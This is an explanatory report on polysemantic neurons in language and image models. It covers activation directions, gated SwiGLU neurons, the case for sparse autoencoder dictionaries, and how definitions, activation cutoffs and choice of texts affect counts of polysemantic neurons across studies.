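# Polysemantic neurons and the search for interpretable directions with learned dictionaries

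## Neurons, directions and dictionaries

A neuron in an artificial neural network is polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons make mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a trained network does in terms of its parts, more difficult, because you can't tell from the neuron's activity alone which of the four it is responding to. Since 2023, researchers have usually dealt with this by training a second network to find patterns across many neurons, instead of studying neurons one at a time. In the autumn of 2026, several researchers argued that most neurons had been understandable all along.

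### Activation vectors and directions

A network processes its input in layers, and for each input every neuron in a layer outputs one number, its activation. The activations of a whole layer, written in a row, form the layer's activation vector. In a layer of only three neurons, for example, a passage about chess might produce the vector (2, 2, 1) and a passage from a cookbook might produce (1, −2, 2). Real vectors have thousands of entries, and people can't interpret the raw numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training language models to describe whole vectors in sentences. The more common approach is to break the vector into simpler parts.

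Three numbers also mark a point in three-dimensional space. If each axis is one neuron, the coordinate system is called the neuron basis. A direction is a fixed pattern of weights over the neurons, by convention scaled so that their squares add up to one. Multiplying each activation in a vector by the matching weight and adding the results gives the dot product, which measures how much of the direction the vector contains. The direction (⅔, ⅔, ⅓) gives 3 for the chess passage and 0 for the cookbook, while (⅓, −⅔, ⅔) gives 0 and 3.

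A single neuron is also a direction, with all the weight on that neuron. The first neuron is (1, 0, 0). It gives 2 for chess and 1 for cooking, so a researcher who studied it alone would report that it responds to both. The two slanted directions separate the topics cleanly. Infinitely many slanted directions lie between any two axes, so the three neurons are only three of the possible directions.

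Directions can also be added. If a passage about a chess player's favorite recipes produces the sum of the two vectors, (3, 0, 3), the second neuron's activation is zero, although each topic alone had changed it. The value along each slanted direction is still 3. This illustrates the appeal of directions, but the example is artificial because its numbers come from two directions picked in advance. In a real network, nobody knows beforehand which directions matter. It is also uncertain whether features, the properties of the input that the network represents, correspond to directions at all. Researchers call the assumption that they do the linear representation hypothesis.

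### The MLP block and the residual stream

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position, the residual stream. It starts as a vector that stands for the token, and every layer adds to it twice: once from an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and once from an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), which works on each position separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the stream after layer *i* as a running sum:

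*r*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ₋₁ + *a*ᵢ + *m*ᵢ

where *a*ᵢ is the attention output and *m*ᵢ the MLP output. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for each possible next token.

The neurons sit inside the MLP block, which has three stages. First, an input projection takes the dot product of the (normalized) residual stream with each neuron's input weights. A nonlinearity then transforms each resulting number separately. The simplest nonlinearity, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Finally, an output projection multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's output vector, sums the products, and passes the total to the residual stream. In this report, "neuron" means one of these hidden units, and its activation is the value after the nonlinearity. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term the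 same way.

Researchers can study a neuron's input side or its output side. Much of the older work examined only which texts make a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) emphasizes the output side, where a neuron can only add its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, whatever the text. Even Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model by current standards, has 442,368 neurons to study, with 12,288 in each of its 36 layers.

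### Gated neurons and their two signs

In a ReLU layer, like the one that Bricken and colleagues took apart, each neuron has one vector of input weights and its activation is never negative. Most current language models use a different design, the gated neuron, with two input vectors. The commonest version is SwiGLU, which *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists in the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families. Google's Gemma models use a close relative. The activation is

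activation = Swish(*g*) × *u*

where *g*, the gate value, is the dot product of the residual stream with the neuron's gate vector, and *u* is its dot product with the other input vector, the up-projection. Swish(*g*) is *g* times a number between 0 and 1 that rises with *g*, so it stays close to *g* when *g* is large and positive and close to zero when *g* is large and negative.

With *g* = 3, the activation is about 5.7 when *u* = 2 and about −5.7 when *u* = −2. With *g* = −3 and *u* = 2, it is only −0.3, because the gate is nearly shut. A gated neuron can therefore have a large positive or a large negative activation. It adds its output vector to the residual stream in the first case and subtracts it in the second, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. They illustrate this with a neuron whose gate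 vector stands for "a verb comes next" and whose other two vectors both stand for the word *review*. When a verb is due, the neuron pushes the stream further in the direction it already leans, whether toward *review* or away from it.

A neuron's negative activations can affect what the model predicts. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token *John* both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes *John* by subtracting its output vector. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention *John*.

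For this reason, several recent studies count each sign as a separate unit. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, give a geometric justification. At high activations, the neuron behaves almost like the product *g* × *u*. Strong positive activations then correspond to the input direction given by the sum of the up and gate vectors, and strong negative activations to the up vector minus the gate vector. These two directions are roughly at right angles, and the outputs are exact opposites. In effect, one gated neuron is two simple neurons that share their weights. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that records how Qwen3-8B answers "Who are you?" when a single neuron is pushed up or down, likewise has a separate entry for each direction.

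How polysemantic a network looks depends on whether a study counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as one unit or two. The second neuron in the chess example, with activation 2 on chess and −2 on cooking, could count as one unit that responds to two unrelated topics or as two single-purpose units. The percentage of single-purpose units in a 2026 study that counts signs separately is therefore not directly comparable with the percentage in a 2023 study of ReLU neurons.

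### Why the neuron basis is privileged

Neurons are only three directions out of infinitely many, but they get special attention because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons receive the inputs (1, −1). ReLU turns this into (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The result therefore depends on where the axes lie. A basis is called privileged when the architecture treats its axes differently from other directions, and this creates some pressure for features to line up with the axes.

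In theory, a single coordinate of the residual stream should mean no more than any other direction. The blocks take dot products with the stream and add vectors to it, so if one rotated the whole stream and all the weights that touch it to match, the model would compute the same thing. In trained models, however, individual coordinates do stand out. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigated why. It ruled out layer normalization and the finite precision of computer arithmetic, and provisionally attributed the effect to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate.

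Experimental results depend on whether the units are MLP activations or coordinates of the MLP's output. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that suffices for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The sets were about a hundred times smaller with MLP activations, which are in the privileged basis, than with output coordinates. Earlier comparisons had used output coordinates as the baseline for dictionaries, so they had not tested neurons in the sense used here.

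A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with individual neurons but doesn't guarantee it. It is therefore reasonable to look at neurons first, but researchers still have to observe whether the features are there.

### The argument for dictionaries

A dictionary is a learned set of directions, usually many more than the layer has neurons. The sum of a few of these directions, each scaled by its own activation, approximates the layer's activation vector. The most common kind of dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns its directions by reconstructing activation vectors from only a few of them at a time.

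Each entry, with its direction and its activations, is a learned feature. For a layer of 512 neurons Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries, and concentrated on one with 4,096. The case for going to this trouble has four premises:

1. Neurons are polysemantic.
2. The features of the network lie along directions other than the neurons. (The usual explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions.)
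3. Sparse dictionaries recover those directions.
4. The recovered features are more interpretable than the neurons.

Therefore researchers should study learned features instead of neurons.

Each premise needs its own evidence, because one can be true when another is false. A neuron may respond to unrelated things even without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues themselves show. A dictionary might also contain entries that are easy to label but don't correspond to anything the network uses.

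Each of the four is disputed. In the October 2026 Goodfire essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata denies that most neurons are polysemantic in any troubling sense and estimates that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" (one sign of one neuron) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. The figure comes from preliminary audits and, as Cammarata acknowledges, depends on what counts as "one thing". In a LessWrong reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) reports that larger models need more neurons per token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. This doesn't measure how many neuron poles have one main job, and a test of the 90 percent estimate is still to come.

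*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) argues against treating features as directions, whether or not those directions align with individual neurons. In its experiments, adding one learned direction to a model's activations at four different strengths steered the model toward four different tasks. If a direction's meaning changes with its strength, a list of directions alone does not identify a model's features.

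Shabalin and Piotrowski have doubts about the dictionaries themselves. They studied transcoders, dictionaries that learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input, and found that in late layers around half of the activity came from learned features that closely match a single neuron. The remaining features varied more from one training run to the next, which is a problem if dictionaries are supposed to recover something already in the model. Neurons were about as interpretable as learned features when the test used only each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably less interpretable when it used the whole range.

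Someone can accept all four premises and still resist the conclusion. A dictionary only approximates the network it describes, and Arora and colleagues object that the part it fails to reconstruct becomes an error term that nobody can interpret. Analyzing neurons directly leaves no such error and requires no extra training. Dictionaries are therefore worth using only if learned features improve on neurons by enough to make up for what the approximation loses.

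## What makes a neuron polysemantic

The case for dictionaries starts from the premise that neurons are polysemantic, but the usual definition of that term is loose. Bricken and colleagues apply it to neurons that "respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs", so whether a neuron qualifies depends on the observer's judgment. Cammarata describes an even broader usage, which covers both neurons that appear to have several unrelated functions and neurons that look impossible to understand. These are different findings, because a neuron that nobody can describe may respond to many topics or may do one thing that nobody has recognized yet.

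To decide whether a neuron is polysemantic, a researcher has to choose what counts as one concept, how strong an activation must be to count as a response, which texts to test, and whether to judge the neuron by what makes it fire or by what it adds to the model's output. Two researchers who choose differently can both apply the definition correctly and still disagree about the same neuron.

### Broad concepts, spread-out concepts and ambiguous words

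A neuron can respond to many things and still represent one concept. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the small versions represented coarser concepts. One neuron might respond to many kinds of car, where a larger version had separate neurons for specific cars. The small model's neuron is broad but not polysemantic, because someone who has seen it fire on sedans and vans would expect it to fire on a pickup truck too. A polysemantic neuron fires on unrelated things, such as sedans and poems, so seeing it fire on some of them doesn't help someone predict the others.

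A concept can also be spread over many neurons. In the chess and cooking example, chess was spread out because it activated all three neurons, and the first neuron was polysemantic because it responded to both topics. But a concept can be spread over neurons that aren't polysemantic, since ten neurons could all respond to chess and nothing else. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Spread-out storage is therefore poor evidence that neurons mix unrelated things.

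In linguistics, polysemy is a property of words. "Bank" can mean a lender or the land beside a river, and a model that reads English has to handle both meanings whether or not its neurons are polysemantic. Polysemy still matters for measuring neurons, because texts about lenders and texts about rivers can share a word.

### What counts as one concept

Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that the label can depend on what a researcher treats as a single concept. People also differ in how readily they see patterns. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), annotators read sets of ten sentences and noted whatever the sentences had in common. One annotator recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets and another recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets, although the annotators didn't all read the same sets.

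Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy". It later came to detect "diy" too, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this process recursive generalization. The neuron keeps coming to detect new things, each close to something it already detects. Cammarata attributes most of what still looks like polysemanticity in modern models to this process.

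A chain of related responses can connect two that are unrelated. "Iy" and "diy" share letters, and "diy" and "do it yourself" share a meaning, but the "iy" in "Riyadh" has nothing to do with "do it yourself". A neuron that fires on all of these counts as polysemantic if every pair of responses must be related, but not if a chain of related steps is enough. The chain test is too generous on its own, because a researcher can connect almost any two responses with enough steps.

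Cammarata cares more about why concepts share a neuron than about how many do, and the neuron's development does matter for that question. A network that extends its neurons step by step is easier to study than one that packs concepts together arbitrarily. But a neuron that responds to both Riyadh and shelving is ambiguous however it developed, because someone who sees only that it is active can't tell which of the two the text is about.

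A neuron can also look polysemantic when it represents a single concept that people have no word for. Suppose nobody had thought of wind chill, and a neuron's activation tracked it. A researcher would see the neuron fire on reports of frost and on reports of gales, and would record two unrelated topics. The neuron would look polysemantic until somebody thought of wind chill. So the number of neurons that count as polysemantic can fall as descriptions improve, even if the network doesn't change.

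It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and invent a single concept to cover unrelated inputs. A neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a researcher could say that it detects "two shiny round things above an opening". Such a description can be checked by testing it on new inputs. If the wind-chill description is right, the response should be weaker to a still, frosty morning than to an equally cold and windy one. If the shiny-things description is right, the neuron should also respond to other objects with the same layout. A description whose predictions hold identifies one concept, even if the language has no word for it, while one whose predictions fail only restates the examples it was based on.

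### How weak an activation still counts

A neuron's strongest activations are usually the easiest to summarize. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the *Titanic* that responds weakly to stories about other voyages and about steam engines and other technology of the period. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump. In Cammarata's experience, examining weaker activations mostly turns up more related things, and seldom makes a neuron that seemed clear look incoherent.

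The type of cutoff a study uses can matter as much as how high the cutoff is. Some studies keep every activation above a fraction of the neuron's maximum, and others keep a fixed percentage of its top activations. Suppose a neuron's strongest activation is 10, and it rises above 5 on one token in 100,000 and above 1 on one token in 100. A cutoff at half the maximum keeps one token in 100,000. A cutoff at the top 1 percent keeps a thousand times as many, nearly all of them with activations between 1 and 5. A study might therefore report that the neuron responds to the *Titanic* if it uses the first cutoff, or to sea travel and old machinery if it uses the second.

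One argument for concentrating on strong activations is that the model depends on them more. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had most of their downstream influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This pattern may be weaker in other models, so a cutoff that discards little of importance in Qwen may discard a good deal elsewhere. inneratom-ai measured what share of its neurons a model must keep on each token for its loss, a measure of prediction error, to rise by no more than 2.9 percent. The Gemma 3 models needed between 21.5 percent, for the largest, and 37.9 percent, whereas Tigges and colleagues had needed about 7.8 percent of the neurons in the active parts of Qwen.

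### Which texts the researcher samples

Bolukbasi and colleagues showed how much the interpretation of a neuron can depend on the choice of texts. They collected the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Each set alone suggested a simple interpretation. The neurons in the study averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

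The study also included random directions. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the neurons' sets of top sentences, in 82 percent of the sets for random directions, and in only 14 percent of sets of randomly chosen sentences. Strong activation therefore produced patterns whether or not the direction meant anything, so the patterns are not enough to show that these neurons were polysemantic. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Each dataset occupies its own region, and sentences close together within a region tend to be alike. The sentences furthest along any direction are often close neighbors, so they have something in common.

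They also divided each dataset into five bands by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from band to band. Within a single dataset, 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, but only 1.9 percent showed one in all four datasets. Some directions have a consistent relation to certain words, but most trends in one dataset don't carry over to the others.

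Their "neurons" were the 768 coordinates of BERT's final vector for a sentence, not hidden units of an MLP block, so the percentages don't measure how polysemantic MLP neurons are. The warning about method applies more widely. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises a similar worry about the 2026 results from Goodfire, the company where Cammarata and Tigges work. The post asks which texts those results are based on and suggests trying stranger ones: gibberish, jailbreak prompts, system prompts, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. A neuron with one function in ordinary web text could have another in a jailbreak, where a safety researcher would most want to know about it.

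*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons predicting a specific next token are less prone to the problem, since they should promote that token in any context. The paper took its prompts for each neuron from at least two different parts of the Pile, a large, varied collection of text. However, it examined only the neurons' strongest activations, and it acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text.

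### Whether to read the input or the output

Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on whether we judge it by its inputs or its output. One Llama neuron responds to text about password cracking, where a common tool is called John the Ripper, and to text about the authorship of a Gospel. These topics are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the token *John* in both cases.

Cammarata reports a milder version of the same problem. A tool attributed several unrelated functions to the *Titanic* neuron because the tool examined only the text before each activation. Often the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" came next.

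A neuron's output vector is fixed, so activations of the same sign always push the model in the same direction. Judged by its output, a neuron is polysemantic only if that vector combines unrelated things, for example by promoting both *John* and *turbine*. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. That figure counts cases, not neurons, and it answers a narrower question than the one Bricken and colleagues asked, because a neuron that fires on a hundred unrelated topics could still have an output that doesn't count as polysemantic.

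Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) propose a way to judge a neuron from its weights alone. They project the weights onto the model's vocabulary, which gives each token a score, and measure the kurtosis of the scores. Kurtosis is high when a few scores are extreme and the rest are close to the average. They observe that neurons with one coherent concept have high kurtosis. The method runs no text through the model, so it needs no dataset or activation cutoff. It still leaves open what counts as one concept, because a vector with extreme scores only for *John* and *turbine* would also have high kurtosis.

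Whether to interpret a neuron by its inputs or its output depends on the purpose. The output is the better guide to how the neuron affects a prediction. It is less helpful for monitoring a model for signs of hacking, because a *John* neuron can be active in conversations about either passwords or scripture.

### The word "bank"

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, investigated how often neurons look polysemantic only because two meanings share a word. They chose 407 nouns and verbs, each with two very different senses, from a collection of sentences in which people had labeled the senses of some of the words. They recorded the MLP activations at the word in question and compared pairs of sentences in a two-by-two design:

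| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (lender) in both | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (river) |
| **Different word** | "bank" (lender) and a synonym | two unrelated words |

For each pair, they calculated the cosine similarity of the activation vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, pairs that shared a word were more similar than pairs that shared a meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning.

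To compare layers, they divided the difference between these two conditions by the difference between the two extremes, same word with same meaning and different word with different meaning. If a shared word adds *w* to the similarity, a shared meaning adds *m*, and the two effects simply add up (which a check in the paper supports), the ratio is

*R* = (*w* − *m*) / (*w* + *m*)

In GPT-2, *R* falls from 0.735 in the first layer to 0.290 in the last. Solving for *w* shows that a shared word contributes about 6.5 times as much as a shared meaning in the first layer and slightly less than twice as much in the last.

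We would expect part of this from a model that is working properly. GPT-2's token embeddings already give a ratio of 0.713 before the first layer, so the first layer hardly raises it and the later layers lower it. GPT-2 also processes text from left to right, so it often can't use the words that would settle the sense of "bank" when it processes that word, because they come after it.

Ait Hou and Hwa then looked at individual neurons. They called a neuron sense-blind if its average activations on the two senses differed by less than half a standard deviation. Without using the sense labels, they picked out "form detectors", neurons that fire reliably on one word and much less on others. In GPT-2, 67.3 percent of the form detectors were sense-blind. A simple classifier given only sense-blind neurons identified the right sense 41.9 percent of the time, which is near chance. One given the neurons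 most sensitive to sense was right 91.1 percent of the time.

Sense-blindness alone is a weak sign that a unit detects a word. The paper also applies the test to sparse autoencoders, where 18 to 36 percent of the learned features active on these words were sense-blind. The paper's main example is sense-blind for 232 words and fires on 47.5 percent of all inputs. Any unit that fires that often at a fairly steady level would pass the test without detecting a particular word.

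Shared words inflate counts of polysemantic neurons, but most of the neurons flagged by a standard score stayed flagged after Ait Hou and Hwa corrected it for form detectors. About 57 percent of the pairs of inputs that activated the flagged neurons shared a word, a figure that is high partly because every input contained an ambiguous word. The correction cleared 6.5 percent of the flagged neurons in one middle layer of GPT-2 and 10.4 percent on average across layers. Ait Hou and Hwa regard this as a lower bound because the correction covers only the 50 strongest detectors for each word.

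A "bank" neuron, which responds to the word in its different senses, is polysemantic unless a spelling counts as a concept. Ait Hou and Hwa accept that such a neuron may be useful to the model and argue only that it shouldn't count as evidence of superposition. The *John* neuron raises the same question about outputs, because it promotes one token with largely unrelated uses, including the John in a password cracker's name and the John of the Gospel. If the *John* neuron is single-purpose because it promotes one word, then so is a neuron that responds to only one word.

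### A definition for comparing studies

A definition that works across studies has to include the settings:

A neuron is polysemantic if no description of a single concept predicts its activations on new texts well, but descriptions of two or more unrelated concepts together do. Each concept must also account for at least a stated share of the activations. The definition treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. It applies to a stated collection of texts and counts only activations stronger than a stated cutoff.

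Two concepts are unrelated if a person who knows that the neuron fires on one of them can't pick the other from a list of decoys more often than chance. By this test, the "diy" neuron is polysemantic if "Riyadh" and "do it yourself" each make up a large enough share of its activations, however the two are connected. A spelling counts as a concept, so a neuron that fires only on the spelling "bank" is not polysemantic. If no set of descriptions predicts a neuron's activations, the neuron is unexplained and should be counted separately.

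The output version applies the same test to the tokens and later neurons that the output vector affects. It needs its own label because the *John* neuron can fail the input test but pass the output test.

Whether a neuron with a rare second role counts as polysemantic can depend on the minimum share of activations a study requires for each role. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role involving tornadoes, which a study could count as polysemantic if the minimum is 1 percent but not if it is 10 percent. Studies should also run random directions through the same procedure, since annotators found patterns in random directions in BERT as often as in its neurons.

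## Observations of neurons that respond to unrelated things

The first good evidence for polysemantic neurons came from image networks, where researchers can study a neuron by collecting the photographs that activate it most, called its top images, or by generating a picture through feature visualization. For the latter, a program starts from noise or a blurred photograph, calculates how each pixel affects the neuron's activation, adjusts the pixels to raise it, and repeats. Extra constraints keep the result from looking like static. Top images show what the neuron responds to in practice, while a picture generated from noise shows what causes the response, because the program added everything in it to raise the activation.

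*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an Alignment Forum overview of the evidence, cites a 2013 study by Szegedy and colleagues in which single neurons in image networks seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons.

### Turtles, divers, cats and cars

When a neuron responds to several kinds of image, feature visualization tends to mix fragments of all of them in one picture. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, avoided this by sorting the images first. They used a version of AlexNet, an eight-layer network that assigns photographs to 1,000 categories. For each output neuron, they grouped the images of its category into ten clusters, averaged the 15 images nearest the center of each cluster, and started a separate visualization from each average. The visualizations for the "grocery store" neuron showed rows of fruit,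 a scene with a cashier, and a storefront seen from the parking lot.

That neuron is in the last layer and was trained to respond to exactly one category. So a neuron can have ten quite different pictures and still represent one concept. The researchers chose the number ten themselves and did not settle how to find the true number.

Hidden neurons are harder to judge because they have no assigned category. For each one, Nguyen and colleagues used the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activated it most. Neurons in the first two layers had no noticeable variety, but some in the sixth and seventh seemed to combine very different things. One visualization looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. The neuron's top 15 images included turtles, divers, whales and sharks, and they suggest that "something underwater" may be the best description. Two other methods, which trace a neuron's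 activation back to parts of the image, didn't settle whether such neurons were true mixtures. By the test in the previous section, the underwater neuron looks monosemantic, since someone who knew that it fired on turtles and sharks could probably pick the diver from a list of decoys.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a more convincing case, an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its visualization contains cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. If the neuron detected two shiny round things above an opening, the visualization should show a generic version of that layout. Whiskers and fur also raise the activation, although cars have neither, and a cat's leg has no round things above an opening. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, concede that nobody can entirely rule out a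 deep commonality between a cat's paw and the front of a car, but they consider it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped unrelated features together.

The weights of InceptionV1 provide a different kind of evidence. One neuron in a middle layer detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads this car signal across several neurons that mainly detect dogs, although it could have had an equally clean car neuron. It is hard to argue that the network represents cars and dogs as one concept, because the earlier layer had already separated out the cars.

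*Zoom In* doesn't estimate how common polysemantic neurons are. Olah and colleagues say they spent thousands of hours studying neurons, and they came to think that the typical neuron, or in some cases another direction, was understandable. Polysemantic neurons worried them mainly because the possible meanings multiply when neurons connect. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, one weight stands for 25 possible connections, and a researcher can't consider them separately.

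### Counting the patterns in a language model's neurons

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, made an early count of how many things a language model's neurons respond to, although they weren't looking for polysemantic neurons. They treated the MLP block as a memory, in which a neuron's input weights are a key that matches certain texts and its output vector is the value stored under that key. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer of a 16-layer, 247-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. For each of these 160 neurons, they found the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated it most, and a graduate student in language processing looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of them.

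The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the first nine layers, the patterns mostly involved wording, such as a shared last word, while in later layers more of them were topics. Geva and colleagues presented this as good news because people could recognize what the neurons detect.

Later writers have cited the same 3.6 as evidence of polysemanticity, but the students didn't have to judge whether a neuron's patterns were related. The paper prints the full list for one neuron with two patterns, "ends with the word 'press'" and "press/news related". Of its 25 sentence beginnings, 21 end in "press", and they include players pressing buttons, journalists, and a wrestling move. Four are about news, but three of those also end in "press", so the two patterns mostly describe a response to one word. Two of the three sentence beginnings that fit neither pattern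 end in "switched", one too few to count as a pattern. The average can therefore include nearly the same response twice and leave out a different one.

Only one student examined each neuron, and the study did not compare neurons with random directions. The missing comparison matters because Bolukbasi and colleagues later found that annotators saw patterns in random directions about as often as in neurons.

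In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) automated a similar count for newer models. GPT-4o wrote a deliberately broad description of each neuron from the texts that activated it most, then split the description into separate conditions. A clustering program grouped conditions with similar meanings, and each group counted as one of the neuron's meanings. Depending on the layer, neurons averaged 4.5 to 5.5 meanings in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

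These averages probably overstate how many unrelated meanings the neurons have. GPT-4o had instructions to find every distinct condition, even if the conditions were related. The neurons studied were also the 200 in each layer that fired most often, and these may be broader than most. In the paper's examples, the meanings are usually related. One Llama neuron has three: the token "Rolla", the names of towns known for some institution, and the names of towns anywhere. Rolla is a university town in Missouri, so each meaning includes the one before it. Another neuron has six meanings, all about programming code. An early draft of its list also included words like "calculate" and "compute", arguably the neuron's most distinctive response, but the final list has nothing about calculation.

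Liu and colleagues measure how well their descriptions predict a neuron's activations on new text. However, they compare descriptions before and after polishing, and both versions list the same number of meanings. To find out whether the neurons are polysemantic, one would have to test whether several descriptions predict activations better than the best single description.

Other work from 2026 also reports neurons that appear to respond to unrelated things, such as the Colorado neuron that Tigges and colleagues describe and the neurons that stayed flagged after Ait Hou and Hwa corrected for shared words.

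### Neurons that fire on many phrases

The clearest examples in language models of neurons that respond to unrelated things come from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* by Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023). They chose properties of text, such as whether it is in French, and then looked for neurons that matched them. They used sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from the activations of only a few neurons. A probe limited to one neuron finds the neuron that tracks the property best. They tested more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

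The properties included 21 phrases like "social security" and "prime factors", which mean something different from their separate words. In the early layers, many single neurons looked ideal. A neuron might respond to "prime factors" but not to "prime" or "factors" paired with another word. But when Gurnee and colleagues tested the neurons on a much wider collection of text, the neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". That the phrases are unrelated was the researchers' own judgment, but it is hard to imagine a single concept that would cover them.

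The same neuron also shows how top activations can mislead. Across 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of its 20 top examples were the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who read only those 20 would have concluded that the neuron detects a fragment of German spelling.

A model can still recognize a phrase from neurons that respond to unrelated things. In one layer, three neurons respond to "social security", but each also responds to many other inputs, some of them more strongly. These other inputs differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the sample.

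The study also found neurons that seem to respond to only one thing, mostly in the middle layers. One is active on French text. Another responds to the keyword "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages that use it. Gurnee and colleagues tested such neurons by ablation, fixing one neuron at zero and measuring how much worse the model predicted text. In the 70-million-parameter model, ablating one neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8 percent and barely changed the loss on other text. In the largest model, the increase was only 0.2 percent, so a neuron can respond to only one thing and still have little effect on the model's predictions.

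Even these neurons don't match their features exactly. The French neuron also fires on French names in text that isn't French, and many of the code neurons don't fire inside comments. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't prove that any neuron is monosemantic, because a random sample of text would miss a sufficiently rare second role.

Since a probe selects the neuron that best fits a chosen property, the study can't estimate what share of neurons is clean or mixed. But it suggests that the share depends on depth. The weights in the first quarter of the layers had the pattern Gurnee and colleagues would expect if those layers represented many more features than they have neurons. The later layers showed much less of this pattern.

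### How many neurons have a clear explanation

Elhage and colleagues did estimate a share, as part of an attempt to make neurons cleaner. They replaced the usual nonlinearity in the MLP block with a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to one, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. Multiplying each input by its softmax fraction leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Because a signal shrinks when it is spread over many neurons, this should make the model more likely to give each feature its own neuron.

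To test whether SoLU made neurons easier to interpret, three of the researchers rated neurons from SoLU models and ordinary models without knowing which was which. They spent one or two minutes per neuron looking at about 20 passages in which it fired strongly, and marked it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, about 35 percent of the ordinary neurons and 60 percent of the SoLU neurons were rated interpretable. In the largest models, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the rates were 33 percent for ordinary neurons and 42 percent for SoLU neurons. The raters saw only 60 neurons from each model, so the gap in the largest models is about five neurons and could easily be chance.

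The result also depended on who was rating. One rater passed about 20 percent of the ordinary neurons, while the other two passed about 40 percent, a difference almost as large as the improvement from SoLU. Elhage and colleagues discussed this afterward, and the stricter rater seemed to have been less willing to ignore weak activations.

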